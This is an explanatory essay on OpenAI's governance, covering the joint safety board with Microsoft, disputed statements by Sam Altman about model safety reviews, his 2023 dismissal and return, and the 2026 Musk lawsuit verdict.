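The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of publicly releasing a chatbot based on an unfinished GPT-4 too early. According to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), OpenAI said it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses. Microsoft launched anyway. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, as Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early* points out, but the warning fits the fact that Microsoft had to cap the length of conversations within days of the launch.

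OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to want a delay, because ChatGPT was by then competing with Bing for users. Some Microsoft employees had worried that ChatGPT would "steal the new Bing's thunder". Microsoft had a commercial incentive to move quickly, and it benefited from doing so. Bing's traffic rose by 15 percent early on, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.

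OpenAI seems to have given advice that Microsoft was free to reject. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later description of a joint board that approves deployments by either company. If OpenAI's members on the DSB could have blocked the February launch, they either chose not to or accepted it despite their doubts. No public account describes a formal vote against it. Microsoft started the India trial before the DSB had made a decision, so the question of a veto did not arise there.

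OpenAI also had few practical ways to stop Microsoft. The Journal reported that a few teams at Microsoft had access to the code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenAI's models. A company that holds the weights can run the model on its own computers without the developer's help. OpenAI could have threatened to withhold its next model or go to court, but Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and supplied its computing power.

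## Was OpenAI misinformed from within about what the joint board had approved?

OpenAI was probably misinformed from within on two occasions. In late 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's nonprofit board that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. In 2023, he told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the DSB's review, but the company's top lawyer gave her a different account. There is fairly strong evidence that both statements were wrong, but much weaker evidence that Altman knew this at the time.

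### Three enhancements to GPT-4

Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal investigation made the story of the enhancements widely known. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

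Neither that summary nor thezvi's identifies the enhancements, so it is hard to judge how risky the other two were. But the phrase "somewhat controversial" suggests someone had already raised doubts about them. If so, the directors had more reason than usual to rely on the DSB's approval.

Sworn testimony supports Hagey's account. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, gave a deposition in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. In extracts published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), a lawyer asked her whether Altman's statement about the three enhancements was among the incidents that led to his dismissal. She answered that it "was a factor", which suggests she did not think the statement was true. Toner had also said on a podcast in 2024, before Hagey's article appeared, that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

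Both women voted to dismiss Altman, so they have an interest in showing they had good reasons. The documents Toner received would be better evidence than anyone's memory, but neither company appears to have published them.

Altman may have made an honest mistake. A subordinate could have told him that all three enhancements had passed, or he could have heard that the reviewers had no objections and taken this as approval. Toner herself described the DSB's early methods as slapdash, which makes such a mix-up more plausible. Still, he was wrong about two of the three, and a chief executive ought to check approvals before reassuring his directors about them.

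GPT-4 was still months from its public release, and the DSB could have approved the other two before then, so OpenAI did not necessarily release them without approval.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, on November 6, 2023. Murati described the dispute over its review in a video deposition played in court in May 2026. Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that she testified Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said, "No."

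Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. Kwon was reportedly "confused" about where Altman had got the idea. Peters does not name the model, but McCauley, in her deposition, and Hagey both name GPT-4 Turbo when describing what is almost certainly the same episode.

Accounts conflict on whether the DSB then reviewed the model. Murati testified that she made sure it went through the board, to be safe. One of Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI released it without a review, and thezvi also refers to a "decision not to go through the safety board".

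Murati's version is the most credible of these because she was under oath and describing something she had done herself, whereas a lawyer's contention is not evidence. She had a reason to present her own conduct well, but she was testifying about Altman's failings, and a skipped review would have made him look worse. So GPT-4 Turbo probably did get a review. Peters gives no date for it, and if it took place after the November announcement, the lawyer's claim would be partly right too.

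The evidence about what Altman said comes mostly from Murati. McCauley testified that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and also a director, had written a memo with dozens of examples of alleged dishonesty, largely supported by screenshots from Murati's Slack account. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, other directors had asked him to collect this material. Murati's testimony, Sutskever's memo and McCauley's recollection are therefore not independent of one another.

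The screenshots are nevertheless good evidence, because they date from before the dismissal and the lawsuit, when nobody was preparing testimony. Kwon's answer is even better evidence, because he stayed at OpenAI after Altman's return and is now its chief strategy officer, so he had little to gain from contradicting his boss.

Kwon's answer to Murati doesn't prove that Altman lied. Another lawyer in the department could have given Altman informal advice, or Altman could have misread a cautious answer as a clear one. Murati could not have known everything he had heard.

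Altman may have been right that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review. The DSB's thresholds concerned capability, and a cheaper version of a model it had already reviewed might not have crossed a new one. thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to be dismissed, calls skipping the review "not crazy" but objects to the claim about the lawyers. The objection is fair. Murati could have disputed a technical argument that the model was too similar to GPT-4 to need a review, but by citing the legal department, Altman presented the question as already settled by people whose job was to interpret the rules.

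David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, said that "if something needs to be subject to safety review, it needs to happen," according to AIChief. Schizer took no part in either episode, and his opinion doesn't help establish whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review or got one.

### The dismissal and the return

The board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. It announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. McCauley's deposition is more specific. A lawyer put six incidents to her, and she agreed that each had played a part:

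- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that the DSB had approved all three GPT-4 enhancements.
- He did not tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint review.
- He did not inform them before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He falsely claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He falsely claimed that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need the DSB's review.

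Half of the list concerns the DSB, but that probably overstates its importance, because the lawyer chose the incidents and the questions don't rank them. On the first incident, McCauley said only that the failure to add independent directors and a safety expert had "exacerbated our concerns". According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that a pattern of behavior led to the dismissal, not any one action. Hagey called the false claim about McCauley, which didn't concern safety reviews, the most egregious lie. The DSB incidents gave the directors three fairly concrete examples of a wider complaint about honesty.

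Altman returned within five days. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft was discussing hiring Altman and most of his team. Heath reports that OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated the cost of buying out their shares at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal but withdrew his support because, he testified, he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". Toner and McCauley left the board.

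Murati also changed sides and soon wanted Altman back. The directors had made her interim chief executive without telling her why they had dismissed him, although much of their evidence came from her. She was the person best placed to explain the GPT-4 Turbo dispute to the staff, but she did not know it was one of the board's reasons. According to thezvi, the directors said little in public largely to protect her as a source. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

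### The replies

Satya Nadella complained that no one had given him clear incidents to explain the dismissal. His complaint was reasonable, because Microsoft shared the DSB with OpenAI. The directors could have told him about the enhancements without exposing Murati, since Toner had found the discrepancy herself. Their silence made it easy to believe that they had no serious reasons, but it is weak evidence that the incidents didn't happen, because the screenshots already existed.

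OpenAI's main reply is the review it commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI announced the outcome in March 2024 and said the firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the earlier board, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticized them for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

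That finding is compatible with McCauley's list, because a director can think GPT-4 Turbo is safe and still lose trust in a chief executive who gives a false account of what the lawyers said. Murati's testimony fits this reading, since she called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". Her testimony is a good reason not to describe the dismissal as a revolt over dangerous models, but it doesn't make Altman's statement about the legal department any more accurate.

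OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, and the summary does not address the enhancements or GPT-4 Turbo. Outsiders can't tell whether the firm looked into these episodes and accepted an innocent explanation, or believed the allegations but considered them too minor to require a dismissal. Robertson and colleagues report that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that her main concern was that the investigators had not told the public what really happened. Zilis is close to Musk and testified for his side, but her complaint is reasonable.

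The supervision of the review is also open to some doubt. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, oversaw WilmerHale's work. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had earlier proposed him as a director. She recalled that Taylor had mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman when another director interviewed him. Taylor and Summers rejected Toner and McCauley's criticisms in The Economist in May 2024 and wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming in their months of working with him. Their experience is relevant, but it began after the events in dispute, when Altman knew his candor was under scrutiny.

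Altman testified in May 2026. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility by citing the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner. Altman countered that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. This may well be true, and is a good reason to be wary of Musk's case, but it has no bearing on what Altman told Murati about OpenAI's lawyers. When The Verge asked Altman why the board had lost trust in him, he replied that it was "a better question for them".

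### What the directors could find out for themselves

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss Altman, but it depended on him for much of its information. Staff who ultimately worked for Altman carried out the reviews, and he reported the results. He could therefore influence the evidence the directors used to judge him, which made it very difficult for them to check his work.

When directors discovered things on their own, it was often by accident. Toner learned about the release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. An employee mentioned the India test after a meeting. Adam D'Angelo, a fellow director, heard questions at a dinner about the structure of OpenAI's startup fund, and the emails that followed showed that Altman owned it. Toner testified that she "was used to the board not being very informed about things".

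The enhancements were an exception because Altman had mentioned the approvals, which gave Toner a claim to check by asking for documents. Directors who rely on the chief executive can sometimes catch a false statement this way, but they will usually miss an omission, such as his silence about India.

Executives could have told the directors more, but doing so was risky. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's account, after Murati complained about Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. He may have wanted a witness to a difficult conversation, but an executive in her position would still have learned that speaking to directors had consequences. When she and Sutskever eventually brought the directors evidence, they did so privately, and the directors felt unable to disclose its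 source.

The board might have been better informed if more of its members had understood safety reviews. Heath reports that OpenAI considered four AI safety experts as directors in 2023: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds and helped cause a deadlock. There is a fair argument for his candidates, since OpenAI was growing very fast and its board had little business experience. But a safety expert would have been more likely to ask what the DSB had approved and to understand the answer.

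Every board relies on managers for information because directors can't check every statement. For most business decisions this is acceptable, because poor results eventually show up in sales or accounts. But a skipped safety review may have no visible effect for years, or until something goes badly wrong. Fortune (2024) quotes Toner as saying that Altman could always offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each problem. Directors without another source of information had no good way to tell whether these explanations were true.

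A simple remedy would have been for the DSB to send its decisions directly to the directors of both companies. A one-page notice for each model could have listed the approved enhancements, leaving Altman no opportunity to misstate them. Microsoft's members of the DSB presumably knew which enhancements had passed, but no known procedure required them to tell OpenAI's directors.

OpenAI's later arrangements partly address this problem. Fortune (2025) reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, can attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. He no longer needs Altman to pass it on. But that board also gets much of its information from management, so Kolter could still miss anything managers leave out.

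McCauley testified that OpenAI's governance failures were a reason for stronger government regulation of advanced AI. If the decisions come down to one chief executive while the public good is at stake, she said, "that's very suboptimal". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports her concern that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work.

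The two DSB episodes partly support her. They show that even directors who can legally dismiss a chief executive may be unable to verify what he tells them, so promises of internal oversight deserve some skepticism. But a regulator that relied on the company's own reports would have the same problem. Regulation would help mainly if officials could demand the underlying documents and punish false statements. OpenAI's directors either lacked these powers or could use them only by dismissing Altman.

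### What the court decided

The court did not rule on safety reviews, and none of the claims concerned whether anyone had broken the DSB's rules. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and others of betraying its nonprofit mission. OpenAI (2026) noted in a court filing that Microsoft faced only the claim that it had aided and abetted a breach of charitable trust.

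On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not rule on the allegations.

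OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk occurred before certain cut-off dates, which The American Bazaar gives as August 5, 2021, November 14, 2021 and August 5, 2022, depending on the claim. Altman's statements about the enhancements and GPT-4 Turbo came after all three. They mattered at the trial as evidence about his honesty and OpenAI's priorities, not as the harm Musk was suing over. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman misinformed his colleagues.

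Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's factual findings. According to Fortune (2026), she said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she "was prepared to dismiss on the spot". Even a successful appeal would revive only Musk's claims about OpenAI's charitable mission, so a second trial would not have to settle what the DSB had approved.
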